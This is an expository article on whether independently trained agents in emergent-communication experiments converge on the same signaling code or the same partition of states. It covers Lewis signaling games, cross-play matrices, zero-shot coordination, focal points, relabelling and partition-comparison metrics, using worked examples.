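# Do Independently Trained Agents Invent the Same Language? Convergence of Emergent Communication Protocols

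## The question and the games used to study it

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which researchers give artificial agents a shared task and a set of initially meaningless symbols, reward the agents for succeeding together, and study the code that develops. The method came from evolutionary linguistics, where researchers used it to simulate the origin of language. About ten years ago, researchers began applying it to deep neural networks. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) survey that decade in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*. The agents in their survey begin with no training on human language, so a pair develops a new language. If the experiment is repeated with fresh agents, do they invent the same language? If not, do they at least sort the world into the same categories?

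A small invented example shows why these are separate questions. In pair A, a sender sees one of four objects and transmits a number from 1 to 4. The receiver sees only the number and names an object, and both score a point if the object is right. After enough practice, the receiver is always right. Pair B learns the same game independently and does equally well, and then the two pairs swap receivers.

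| Object | Number in pair A | Number in pair B | What receiver B names when sender A sees the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 2 | drum |
| boot | 2 | 3 | apple |
| candle | 3 | 4 | boot |
| drum | 4 | 1 | candle |

Every round now fails, although both pairs tell apart the same four things. Their languages differ by a relabelling, a one-to-one exchange of signals that leaves the categories unchanged.

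### Lewis's signaling game

The example is a signaling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to explain how signals could get their meaning by convention. Nature picks one of N possible states. The sender observes the state and sends one of N signals. The receiver observes the signal, but not the state, and chooses one of N acts. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise, so neither has any reason to mislead the other. A protocol consists of the sender's rule, which is a function from states to signals, and the receiver's rule, which is a function from signals to acts.

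Lewis supposed that the players choose their rules rationally, with common knowledge of the situation. As *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts, Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, which is much closer to what happens in a neural network. In either version the resting points are Nash equilibria, which are pairs of rules where neither player could do better by changing only its own rule. Skyrms's *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (2008) illustrates three kinds of equilibrium with a three-state game. The examples below follow his, with success rates that assume all three states are equally likely.

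| Equilibrium | Sender's rule | Receiver's rule | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaling system | state 1 → signal 3; state 2 → signal 2; state 3 → signal 1 | signal 3 → act 1; signal 2 → act 2; signal 1 → act 3 | 3 in 3 |
| Partial pooling | state 1 → signal 3; states 2 and 3 → signal 1 | signal 3 → act 1; signals 1 and 2 → act 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Pooling | every state → signal 1 | every signal → act 3 | 1 in 3 |

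Whether partial pooling is an equilibrium depends on how the receiver would respond to signal 2, which the sender never uses. If the receiver responded with act 2, the sender would gain by sending signal 2 in state 2, so partial pooling would not be an equilibrium. Because the receiver treats signals 1 and 2 alike, the sender gains nothing by switching, and partial pooling can persist.

Each equilibrium has a partition, a division of the states into groups whose members receive the same message. The signaling system separates all three states, partial pooling merges states 2 and 3, and pooling merges all three. The partition does not depend on how the signals are numbered. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Lewis Signaling Games* points out that applying the same permutation of the signals to both rules of a signaling system yields another signaling system with the same payoff.

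Skyrms reports that learning does not always find the full partition, even though only signaling systems are strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates alone does worse. He models learning with the replicator dynamics, under which rules spread if they earn more than the average; the same equations also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signaling system, but with three states, a non-negligible share leads to partial pooling. Two runs can therefore end with different partitions even in this small game, one merging states 2 and 3 and the other merging 1 and 2.

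Players also do not always find the better of two signaling systems. Skyrms considers a two-state game in which sending a signal has no penalty in one state and reduces the payoff by 0.3 in the other, with the penalized state differing between the two signals. The penalty applies in every round under one signaling system and never under the other, yet both are strict equilibria, and a population that starts close to the worse one stays with it.

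### The game with neural networks

In the neural version, each rule is a network whose weights, or adjustable numbers, start at random values. Bailey and colleagues find that Lewis's game is by far the most common task in the field. It is usually a referential game, in which the receiver must pick the sender's target out of several candidates. The number of wrong candidates, or distractors, ranges from zero to thousands. With zero distractors, the receiver sees a single object and judges whether it is the target. In the other main form, the reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates and must rebuild the target from the message.

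Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, describe the training loop module by module. The sender's perception module turns the target, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, and its generation module turns that list into a message made of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver's understanding module turns the message back into numbers, its perception module turns the candidates into numbers, and its action module selects one candidate. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. After a batch of rounds, an optimizer slightly adjusts the weights of both networks, and the loop repeats. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) uses the term "emergent language" for the protocol that exists when training ends.

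The adjustment of the sender most often follows a policy gradient. Its weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x),$$

where $x$ is what the sender saw, $m$ is the message it sent, $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ is the probability it gave to that message, and $R$ is the reward. A message that led to success therefore becomes more probable the next time a similar object comes up. Researchers commonly subtract the average reward of the batch from $R$, which steadies the learning and makes a failed message less probable.

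This indirect method is necessary because the choice of a symbol is discrete, so the receiver's error cannot flow back through it to the sender's weights as it would through the layers of a single network. Some experimenters use reinforcement learning for both agents. Others use it only for the sender and train the receiver on the correct answers, which the experimenter knows. Still others replace the discrete choice with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax and train the pair as one network. Rita and colleagues regard this last method as more stable but less realistic, because the exact error passes between the agents "as if they were mentally connected". The sender can also transmit a vector of continuous numbers instead of symbols, a variant that *On The Plurality of Graphs* (2020) mentions and sets aside. Discrete symbols make codes easier to compare, because two senders either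 use the same symbol for an object or they do not, whereas two vectors can be more or less close.

An early experiment shows that a success score reveals little about the categories behind it. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used photographs of 463 everyday concepts, such as cats, apples and cars. Both agents saw two photographs, but only the sender knew which was the target, and it could send one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The agents shared no weights and learned only from whether they succeeded. In the main experiment, every configuration reached 99 or 100 percent success, but the codes differed greatly. A sender whose design led it to compare the two images feature by feature used 58 of the 100 symbols in one configuration, while a more generic sender never used more than two.

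The generic sender scored 99 percent with only two symbols for 463 concepts, which means that its choice of symbol depended on the distractor as well as the target. If each symbol had stood for a fixed half of the concepts, both photographs would have belonged to the same half in about half of the rounds. The receiver would have had to guess in those rounds, and the score could not have risen much above 75 percent. The sender may, for instance, have marked which of the two photographs showed the more animal-like thing; Lazaridou and colleagues found that its symbols roughly followed the line between living and non-living. The states that such a sender partitions are therefore pairs of a target and a distractor, and a list of "words for objects" would misdescribe its code.

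### What independently trained agents still share

Two pairs count as independently trained if neither affected the other's learning. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) describes this condition as senders meeting receivers that they have "never encountered nor influenced during training". The easiest way to produce such pairs is to run one program several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix each run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

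Two runs that differ only in their seed are independent in a limited sense, because they share the data, task, reward, architecture, training method, vocabulary and maximum message length. In the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the agents also received their images as the output of a pretrained vision network. A second pair of agents in that set-up would start with much of the visual world already sorted in the same way as for the first. If the two pairs then agreed on their categories, the agreement could come from the vision network as easily as from the photographs.

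The standard test compares how well agents do with the partners they trained with (self-play) and with agents from other training runs, without further training (cross-play). *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) arranges the results in a grid of every agent against every other, with self-play on the diagonal. The average of the remaining cells is the cross-play score. The grid for each training method holds twelve agents, three of each of four slightly different network designs, so agents trained by "the same method" can differ in architecture. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) separates cross-play between different seeds of one method from cross-play between different methods.

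Zero-shot communication is communication with a partner that an agent never met in training and has had no chance to adapt to. (Researchers also use "zero-shot" for communication about objects never seen in training, which is a different problem.) *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) argues that strangers with fixed protocols should not be able to cooperate effectively unless they happen to have learned the same protocol.

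### Three senses of convergence

Let $f_A$ and $g_A$ be the rules of sender A and receiver A, and $f_B$ and $g_B$ those of pair B. "The two pairs converged" can mean that the senders use the same signals, so that $f_A(s) = f_B(s)$ for every state $s$. It can also mean that the senders have the same partition, so that two states share a signal under $f_A$ exactly when they share one under $f_B$. Or it can mean that receiver B responds correctly to sender A's signals, so that $g_B(f_A(s))$ is the right act for $s$ in all or most states.

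Using the same signals entails having the same partition. The reverse does not hold, as the apple and the drum showed.

Success between strangers also depends on how the receiver interprets signals, which a comparison of the two senders leaves out. If $f_A = f_B$, sender A does exactly as well with receiver B as sender B does, so the cross-play score equals pair B's self-play score. Suppose that in the three-state game the senders are identical and use signal 1 for both states 2 and 3, but receiver A answers this signal with act 2 and receiver B answers it with act 3. Sender A then succeeds in states 1 and 2 with receiver A, and in states 1 and 3 with receiver B.

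When the signals differ, a cross-play score can make the categories look more or less alike than they are. For example, suppose the agents have only two signals for the four objects described earlier, and the receiver chooses between the target and one distractor. The receiver picks the candidate in the group it associates with the signal, and guesses if both candidates are in that group or neither is.

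Pair C sends 1 for the apple and the boot, and 2 for the candle and the drum. Its self-play score, averaged over the twelve combinations of target and distractor, is 83 percent. Pair D uses the same two groups but swaps the signals, so sender C with receiver D scores 17 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Pair E sends 1 for the apple, the boot and the candle, and 2 for the drum. Sender C scores 67 percent with receiver E, much higher than with receiver D, even though C and D group the objects identically. This is because C and E happen to use the same signals for overlapping groups.

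There is less room for this at the highest success rates. If a game has exactly as many signals as states and pair B always succeeds, sender A can always succeed with receiver B only by using the same signals as sender B. Neural experiments usually have more possible messages than states (three positions and ten symbols give a thousand), so a receiver could correctly interpret a message that its own partner never sent. For these reasons, an experiment has to measure agreement in interpretation separately from success. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) measures both how well agents coordinate and how similarly they interpret the signals when they act in separate environments and the signal and the reward are all they both observe.

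### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The question of shared categories also arises in AI alignment, where John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the claim that a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three parts: that a small summary of a system holds the information relevant far away from it, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of learner will converge on them. The usual example is a gas, whose effect on its surroundings can be predicted from its temperature, pressure and volume without tracking each molecule. The hypothesis is contested, for example in *Abstractions are not Natural*. In invented languages, it applies to the partition and not to the choice of signal. Nothing about a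 drum makes 4 a better name for it than 1, so the total failure of pairs A and B to understand each other is no evidence against the hypothesis. Pairs C and E would be stronger evidence against it, even though they understand each other fairly well, because they draw their boundaries in different places.

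## Why separately trained pairs settle on different codes

Suppose a signaling game has N equally likely states and N signals. A sender that never fails gives every state its own signal. It can choose from N signals for the first state, N − 1 for the second and so on, which makes N × (N − 1) × … × 1 = N! perfect codes. Each code has one matching receiver and earns the full reward with it. The game with the apple, boot, candle and drum has 24 perfect codes, and pairs A and B learned two of them.

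Since the reward favours none of these codes, chance decides between them. Experimenters normally draw the initial weights for all symbols from the same distribution, so exchanging the weights of two symbols gives an equally probable starting point. Training from that point leads to the same code with those two symbols exchanged. Training is therefore equally likely to reach each of the N! codes. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) attributes to Skyrms the view that meaning emerges as this symmetry breaks and the players converge on one of several signaling systems.

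### Why strangers score at chance

Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the senders' rules from two independent runs. Receiver B understands sender A's signal for state $s$ only if $f_A(s) = f_B(s)$, which happens with probability 1/N. The expected cross-play score is the average over the states:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} P\big(f_A(s) = f_B(s)\big) = \frac{1}{N}\cdot N \cdot \frac{1}{N} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

On average, the two codes agree on one state, however many states there are. A receiver matched with the other pair's sender therefore does no better on average than one that ignores the signal and names the same state every time.

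With four objects the expected score is 0.25, but individual pairings vary. Of the 24 codes that pair B might learn, 9 agree with pair A's code on no objects, 8 on one, 6 on two and 1 on all four. None agrees on exactly three, because the fourth signal would then have to agree too. About 29 percent of pairings therefore score 0.5 or more by luck, so testing whether codes converge requires many runs.

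There are more possible codes when there are more signals than objects. With ten signals for the four objects, the sender can give each object its own signal in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways. The receiver can respond in any way to the six unused signals without affecting self-play. That allows 4⁶ = 4,096 receivers for each sender, and more than 20 million perfect protocols in all. Two senders now use the same signal for a given object only 10 percent of the time. The expected cross-play score still stays at 25 percent if the receiver always names one of the objects, because correct guesses on signals that its own partner never sent contribute the other 15 percentage points.

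If a message consists of three symbols from a vocabulary of ten, the number of possible senders rises to about 994 billion. A network that builds messages symbol by symbol need not treat all thousand messages alike, so these codes are not all equally probable. Even so, *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) describes symbolic channels as nearly invariant under permutation, with many equally valid codes that are unintelligible across separately trained populations.

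### Ties between partitions

A four-entry dictionary would be enough to translate between pair A's code and pair B's. When there are fewer signals than states, however, each pair must also choose which states share a signal. If two pairs choose differently, no dictionary can translate exactly between their codes.

Take the earlier game with two signals for the four objects and one distractor. A code that puts three objects in one group and one in the other succeeds 75 percent of the time. A code that splits the objects into two pairs, as pair C's does, succeeds 83 percent of the time, and there are three such splits:

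- apple and boot, candle and drum
- apple and candle, boot and drum
- apple and drum, boot and candle

Each split allows two assignments of the signals, so there are six equally good codes. If two runs each end with one of the six at random, their codes can be related in the following ways.

| How the two codes compare | Probability | Success of one pair's sender with the other's receiver | Success after the best relabelling |
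|---|---|---|---|
| Same split, same signals | 1 in 6 | 83% | 83% |
| Same split, signals swapped | 1 in 6 | 17% | 83% |
| Different splits | 4 in 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Average | | 50% | 61% |

The average score before relabelling is again the same as guessing would give. The best possible relabelling raises it only to 61 percent, because in two thirds of the pairings the codes group the objects differently. A raw cross-play score of 50 percent could come from codes that use different labels for the same groups or from codes that group the objects differently, and an experimenter has to try relabelling to find out which.

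The number of ties depends on the game. If the receiver has to name the object without seeing any candidates, it gets two of the four objects right under any split into two groups, so the four splits of three against one tie with the three splits into pairs. Larger games have many more ties. Ten interchangeable objects, for example, can form two groups of five in 126 ways.

All these ties exist because the objects are interchangeable. If the apple and the boot never appeared together as candidates, and neither did the candle and the drum, the first split in the list would always succeed, while the other two would succeed 75 percent of the time. The first split would then be the best, and only the choice of which signal to use for each group would remain arbitrary.

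### Coordinating without shared labels

A designer who knew that an agent would meet strangers might try to avoid arbitrary choices. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* asks which learning rule several designers should agree to use if they build their agents separately, for games they don't know in advance. The designers are allowed to agree on the rule but not on the strategies it produces. This is difficult because of a game's symmetries, which are ways to swap its states, observations and actions without changing its dynamics or rewards.

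The paper illustrates this with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and both receive 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. They can't tell the levers apart, so they can only choose at random, for an expected score of 0.1. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 instead of 1. If both players reason that it is the only lever they can identify and choose it, they each score 0.9. Choosing at random among the other nine gives an expected score of 0.11. Agents trained together don't need this reasoning. They settle on one of the levers worth 1 point, and then fail to coordinate with agents from other runs.

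In the basic signaling game, swapping signals leaves the game unchanged, and no signal stands out as the 0.9 lever does. Without shared labels, therefore, no learning rule can raise the expected score at first contact above 1/N. Unequal payoffs can change this. In Skyrms's game with the 0.3 penalty, the designers could agree on "use the signaling system without the penalty", which does not mention any particular signal.

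Economists studied the same constraint much earlier. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) analysed repeated games whose players want the same outcome but do not know how their partners will choose among several equilibria. In some of their examples, players use precedents to achieve and maintain coordination, but strangers have no precedents to use when they first meet.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) formalizes the designers' problem as a game. Each designer receives a copy of the same problem, with the states, actions, observations and players renumbered at random. The designer trains a full team on that copy and keeps one agent. The experimenter then translates the kept agents back into the original numbering and scores them together. The *label-free coordination problem* is to find the learning algorithm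 that gives the highest expected score when every designer uses it.

Removing the labels does not remove every arbitrary choice. Treutlein and colleagues use a game with two levers and two rounds, in which the players gain 1 point in each round if they match and lose 1 if they do not. After the first round, each sees what the other did. Both must pick at random at first, but if they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either policy has an expected total of 0.5 points, but if one player repeats and the other switches, the expected total is −0.5. Renumbering the levers does not remove the choice between repeating and switching, because a player can recognise a repetition whatever the levers are called. Similarly, in a message of several symbols, a stranger who does not know what any symbol means can still see that one of them occurs twice.

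Treutlein and colleagues prove that the designers can solve the label-free problem by sharing a tie-breaking function that ranks the equally good policies. The function can be as arbitrary as a neural network with random weights, as long as every designer uses the same one. Treutlein and colleagues regard this solution as a fault in the formal problem, because a shared random function is itself an arbitrary convention. They propose letting designers share general ideas for an algorithm but not seeds, parameters or code. A preference for simplicity, which would favour repeating over switching, might count as a general idea. But they concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they leave the new problem informal. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes the related criticism that suppressing arbitrary conventions does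 not settle what the agents should coordinate on when several possible referents remain symmetric. Its method adds a signal from the situation, shared attention.

The right choice also depends on what the designer assumes about the stranger. A stranger trained by ordinary self-play will pull one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, so choosing the 0.9 lever earns no reward. The best response is to choose among those nine at random. The 0.9 lever is the right choice only if the stranger's designer also prepared it to play with strangers.

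Pairs that differ only in their random seed share labels, because output 3 of one pair's sender connects to input 3 of the other pair's receiver. They could use this numbering to settle on the same code, for instance by giving the lowest number to the most common object, but ordinary training gives them no incentive to do so, since any other assignment works equally well within each pair.

### Focal points

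People often coordinate without any prior agreement. The American Economic Association recounts an informal survey in which the economist Thomas Schelling asked his students how they would meet a stranger in New York City if neither could contact the other. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. The station works because it stands out to both people and each expects the other to notice it, even though it offers no higher payoff than any other meeting place. Focal points like this one depend on shared background knowledge, which the label-free problem excludes.

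A focal point can also come from the structure of a problem. Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, showed participants a disk with five equal sectors, two black and three white. Two players won if they picked the same sector, but each saw the disk at a random rotation and possibly flipped over, so they could not use directions such as "top" or "clockwise". In one version, a single white sector lay between the two black ones. Two players who both pick that white sector always match, whereas two who each pick a black sector match half the time.

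To coordinate, a player must notice the special sector and also expect the partner to have noticed it. Suppose a share $p$ of partners notice the sector and pick it, while the rest pick a black sector at random. Choosing the special sector wins with probability $p$, and choosing a black one wins with probability $(1-p)/2$, so the special sector is better only if $p$ exceeds one third. Blume and Gneezy found that some participants failed to coordinate even with themselves, and that people played differently against themselves than against a partner. They conclude that doubts about what the partner had noticed contributed to the failures as much as the difficulty of the puzzle did.

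Unlike networks that start from random weights, language models can read the labels, but they may still favor different codes. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off without losing points. If the other player guesses the animal correctly, both gain 10 points, while a wrong guess loses 10. The first player can instead spend 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5. In one failed round, the reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Pro was that "on" usually means the first option, the cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 described "on" for the dog as the natural convention.

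Agents that wrote their strategies as computer programs often relied on alphabetical order. Some put "cat" before "dog" and, mistakenly, "on" before "off", so they matched "cat" with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they matched "cat" with "off". In German the order of the animals is reversed, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). The words did help in another game, where the agents consistently matched A with 1 and C with 2 and achieved nearly perfect cross-play. Hayler and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol chose to reveal the animal far less often than GPT-5.2, so newer models are not uniformly better at avoiding the gamble.

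### When only one partition is best

Even if nothing makes one signal stand out, the task may still determine the partition. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, state a theorem about when this happens. Their agents act over one or more steps, and the sender can transmit at most R bits at each step. The theorem describes the whole set of optimal protocols, those that earn the highest value possible at that rate. Besides technical assumptions, such as finitely many states and messages, it has three main conditions:

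- **The rate binds.** R is too low for the agents to earn everything that a wider channel would allow, so they have to leave some distinctions out.
- **The tasks are diverse.** Merging two groups of the optimal partition would lose at least a fixed amount of value.
- **There are no ties.** Two different partitions never earn exactly the same value.

Under these conditions, all optimal protocols use the same partition and differ only in labelling. The labelling may vary with the context, meaning the information both agents have at that moment. For example, a pair could use signal 1 for the apple in the first round and signal 2 for it in the second without losing anything, as long as both agents can tell the rounds apart. With four signals and four contexts, one partition allows 24⁴ = 331,776 labellings. In a single-round game, optimal protocols differ only by an ordinary relabelling.

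The proof first shows that the agents need not randomise, which leaves finitely many protocols to compare. The value of a protocol depends on its partition and not on its labels, so if no two partitions tie, exactly one is best. Any two protocols with that partition then differ only in their labels. The no-ties condition carries much of the weight here, since it comes close to assuming that the best partition is unique. Its justification is that ties disappear under almost any small change to the rewards. Chauhan and Bera used a language model to help with the proofs, and they also checked the result by enumerating every protocol in small cases. One set of cases gave these results:

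| Signals | Bits | Does the rate bind? | Best value | Families of optimal protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | yes | 0.950 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.585 | yes | 0.975 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | no | 1.000 | 1 |

A family here is a set of protocols that are all relabellings of one another. An invented task produces the same numbers. Suppose the receiver must name one of four objects: an apple, a boot, a candle or a drum. It scores 1 for the right answer, 0.9 for confusing the apple with the boot or the candle with the drum, and 0 for any other mistake. With two signals, the best sender uses one for the apple and boot and the other for the candle and drum, which gives an average score of 0.950. A third signal lets the sender separate one of these pairs. Either choice raises the average to 0.975, and no relabelling turns one choice into the other, so there are two families. With four signals, the sender can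 distinguish every object, so there is again only one partition. The theorem's conditions do not cover this last case, and with more than four signals the partition could vary again, because a sender could use several signals for one object.

The theorem does not apply to symmetric tasks because they create exact ties between partitions. Swapping the apple and the boot with the candle and the drum leaves the invented task unchanged, so a partition that separates the first pair must yield the same reward as one that separates the second. More generally, if a symmetry of the task turns a best partition into a different one, both are best. Researchers often design signaling games with equally likely states and equal penalties for all mistakes, which gives the games many such symmetries.

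The theorem concerns the best protocols and does not imply that training will find them. Suppose the penalty for confusing the apple with the boot is 0.11 instead of 0.10. With three signals, the best sender now separates the apple from the boot and scores 0.9750, while one that separates the candle from the drum scores 0.9725. This breaks the tie, but a pair that has learned the worse code cannot easily reach the better one. To free a signal, it would first have to merge the candle and the drum, which would lower its score to 0.9475. Two runs could therefore end with different partitions. When Chauhan and Bera tested codes that agents had learned, relabelling restored little of the lost understanding.

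## Testing pairs that differ only in random seed

When training runs differ only in their random seed, any disagreement between their codes comes from chance. A low cross-play score can mean that the runs use different labels for the same categories, or that the categories themselves differ. To distinguish these cases, researchers also search for the relabelling that best matches the two codes, compare the categories directly, and try to read one run's messages with a decoder from another.

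### The cross-play matrix

In the grid of all pairings, known as the cross-play matrix, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the average score of sender $i$ with receiver $j$, $J(f_i, g_j)$. With $S$ training runs, the self-play and cross-play scores are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(f_i, g_i), \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(f_i, g_j).$$

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers take a small gap between these two scores to mean that agents work as well with new partners as with their training partners. They take a large gap to mean that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions from training.

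The matrix has many more cells than independent results. Twenty-five runs give 600 cross-play cells, because sender 1 with receiver 2 is a different test from sender 2 with receiver 1. Each run appears in 48 of those cells. Wolski and colleagues found that three runs in one set of eight produced noticeably weaker agents. Those three would appear in 36 of the 56 cross-play cells of a full matrix and could make the training method look bad. To get valid confidence intervals, Wolski and colleagues used each run in only one cross-play pairing per version of their program.

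They also tested whether changing the seed is a fair substitute for using a program written by someone else. They trained agents for the cooperative game Yokai with Other-Play, a method designed to keep agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. They made 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as the type of network, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 whose agents played well enough with their own partners. Pairs of separately trained agents scored 4.89 on average when both came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions. For this method and game, testing only across seeds gave nearly the same score as testing across versions. An ordinary training method, which leaves conventions to chance, could be more sensitive to differences between versions.

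### Finding the best relabelling

A relabelling works as a dictionary between a sender and a receiver from another run. For two senders, the agreement after the best relabelling is

$$\max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\big[\sigma(f_A(s)) = f_B(s)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one exchanges of signals, and the bracket counts 1 if the two signals match and 0 if they don't. An experimenter can also put the dictionary between sender A and receiver B and choose the one that gives the highest score in the game.

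The number of possible relabellings grows from 24 with four signals to more than 3.6 million with ten. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) applies it to a similar problem outside emergent communication. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many separate features. The algorithm pairs the features of two autoencoders trained with different seeds. Even with the best matching, only 42 percent of the features counted as shared.

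Pair C, from the earlier example, uses signal 1 for the apple and boot and signal 2 for the candle and drum. Pair D groups the objects the same way but swaps the signals. The senders of C and D never use the same signal for the same object, but relabelling one sender's signals makes them agree on all four.

Another pair, F, uses signal 1 for {2, 3} and signal 2 for {4, 1}. Senders C and F agree on the boot and the drum. After a swap, they agree on the apple and the candle, so their agreement is 1/2 either way, the lowest possible result. With only two signals, a swap turns every disagreement into an agreement, so the better of the two labellings always reaches at least 1/2.

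### Comparing the partitions directly

Mutual information makes the search for a dictionary unnecessary. It measures how much one sender's signal reveals about the signal that another sender would use for the same state:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of states for which sender A uses signal $a$ and sender B uses signal $b$. Swapping the names of the signals changes nothing in this sum.

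For C and D, only two combinations of signals occur, each for half of the objects. Each combination contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, so the total is 1 bit, the most a two-signal code can convey. For C and F, all four combinations occur, each for one of the four objects. Since ¼ = ½ × ½, every logarithm is zero, and the codes share 0 bits. When sender C transmits signal 1, sender F is equally likely to use either signal.

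*Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) defines the Rand index as the share of pairs on which two partitions agree, meaning that both put the two items together or both keep them apart. The four objects form six pairs. C and D agree on all six, while C and F agree only in keeping the apple apart from the candle and the boot apart from the drum, which is two of the six.

Two unrelated partitions also agree on some pairs by luck. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

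$$\text{ARI} = \frac{RI - E}{1 - E},$$

where $RI$ is the Rand index and $E$ is its average for random partitions with the same group sizes. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) describes its scale: 1 for matching partitions, 0 for random ones, and possibly less than 0. In the example, a random split into two groups of two matches C's split one time in three and agrees on only a third of the pairs otherwise. That gives $E$ = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The index for C and F is therefore (1/3 − 5/9) ÷ (1 − 5/9) = −1/2.

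The table adds pair E from the earlier example, which uses signal 1 for {1, 2, 3} and signal 2 for {4}.

| Codes compared | Partitions | Same signal | After the best relabelling | Mutual information | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | {1,2},{3,4} and {1,2},{3,4} | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
| C and F | {1,2},{3,4} and {2,3},{4,1} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 bits | −1/2 |
| C and E | {1,2},{3,4} and {1,2,3},{4} | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.31 bits | 0 |

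C and E appear fairly similar until we correct for chance. Any code that separates one object from the other three would agree with C on three of the four objects after relabelling, share 0.31 bits of information with it and agree with it on half of the object pairs. Pair E's code singles out the drum, but singling out any other object would have made it just as similar to C.

Mutual information can also detect a relation that relabelling misses. Suppose a sender gives each of the four objects its own signal. Its signals share 1 bit with C's, so they determine what C would send, though C's signals can't be translated back. A one-to-one relabelling, however, makes the two senders agree on only two objects.

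### Decoders and shuffled controls

A decoder is a lookup table that maps each signal to the state that most often goes with it. The experimenter fits it on one run and applies it to another. The best decoder for pair C maps signal 1 to either the apple or the boot, and signal 2 to either the candle or the drum. It is right half the time on pair C, while always naming the same object would be right a quarter of the time. On pair D, it is never right unless signals 1 and 2 are swapped first, which makes it right half the time.

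Successful transfer doesn't prove that two codes share a partition, because a decoder can sometimes transfer well between codes that have nothing in common. Suppose C's decoder predicts the apple for signal 1 and the candle for signal 2. After a swap, it's right about half the time for pair F too, although C and F share 0 bits. If it had predicted the apple and the drum, it would have been right only a quarter of the time. A decoder also tests only for the meaning that the experimenter chose in advance, so a poor result may mean that the signals stand for something else.

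An experimenter who picks the best of many relabellings will pick one that fits partly by chance. Even if the objects are split into pairs at random, the best relabelling gives an average agreement of 2/3 with C over the three possible splits. The usual safeguard is a shuffled control, in which the experimenter breaks the real correspondence between the codes, for example by matching messages from unrelated situations, and then searches for the best relabelling again. Any agreement found in this control is an artefact.

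The size of the artefact depends on the test. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports a control that kept the trained autoencoders and permuted only the matches between their features. None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed, while 54, 230 and 356 of 512 real matches passed in three settings. In the next experiment, however, the shuffled control recovered half as much as the best real alignment.

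### An aerial observer and a ground vehicle

Chauhan and Bera ran the most thorough of these tests on learned codes, in a physics simulation. An aerial observer can see which of four sectors holds a goal, and a ground vehicle has four seconds to drive there. The goal lies near the centre of its sector, 1.9 metres out, and the vehicle can sense it only within 0.7 metres. The two machines never touch, so the vehicle can learn the sector in time only from the observer's messages. The observer sends one of four codes (2 bits) at each of up to 160 steps.

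The observer and the vehicle trained for 15 million steps. For roughly the first 2 million, the observer in effect used a single code. By the end, the vehicle reached the goal in about 98 percent of episodes with the learned protocol. It reached the goal in 99.9 percent with a sender that Chauhan and Bera programmed to name the sector using the same 2 bits.

Chauhan and Bera also needed to know how well a vehicle could do without messages. Vehicles trained without them learned to stand still and never succeeded, so using them as the baseline would have made any code look useful. Instead, Chauhan and Bera wrote a controller that guesses a sector and drives to its centre. It can sense the goal from there if the goal is in that sector, but it never has time to reach a second one. It succeeded in 24.2 percent of episodes.

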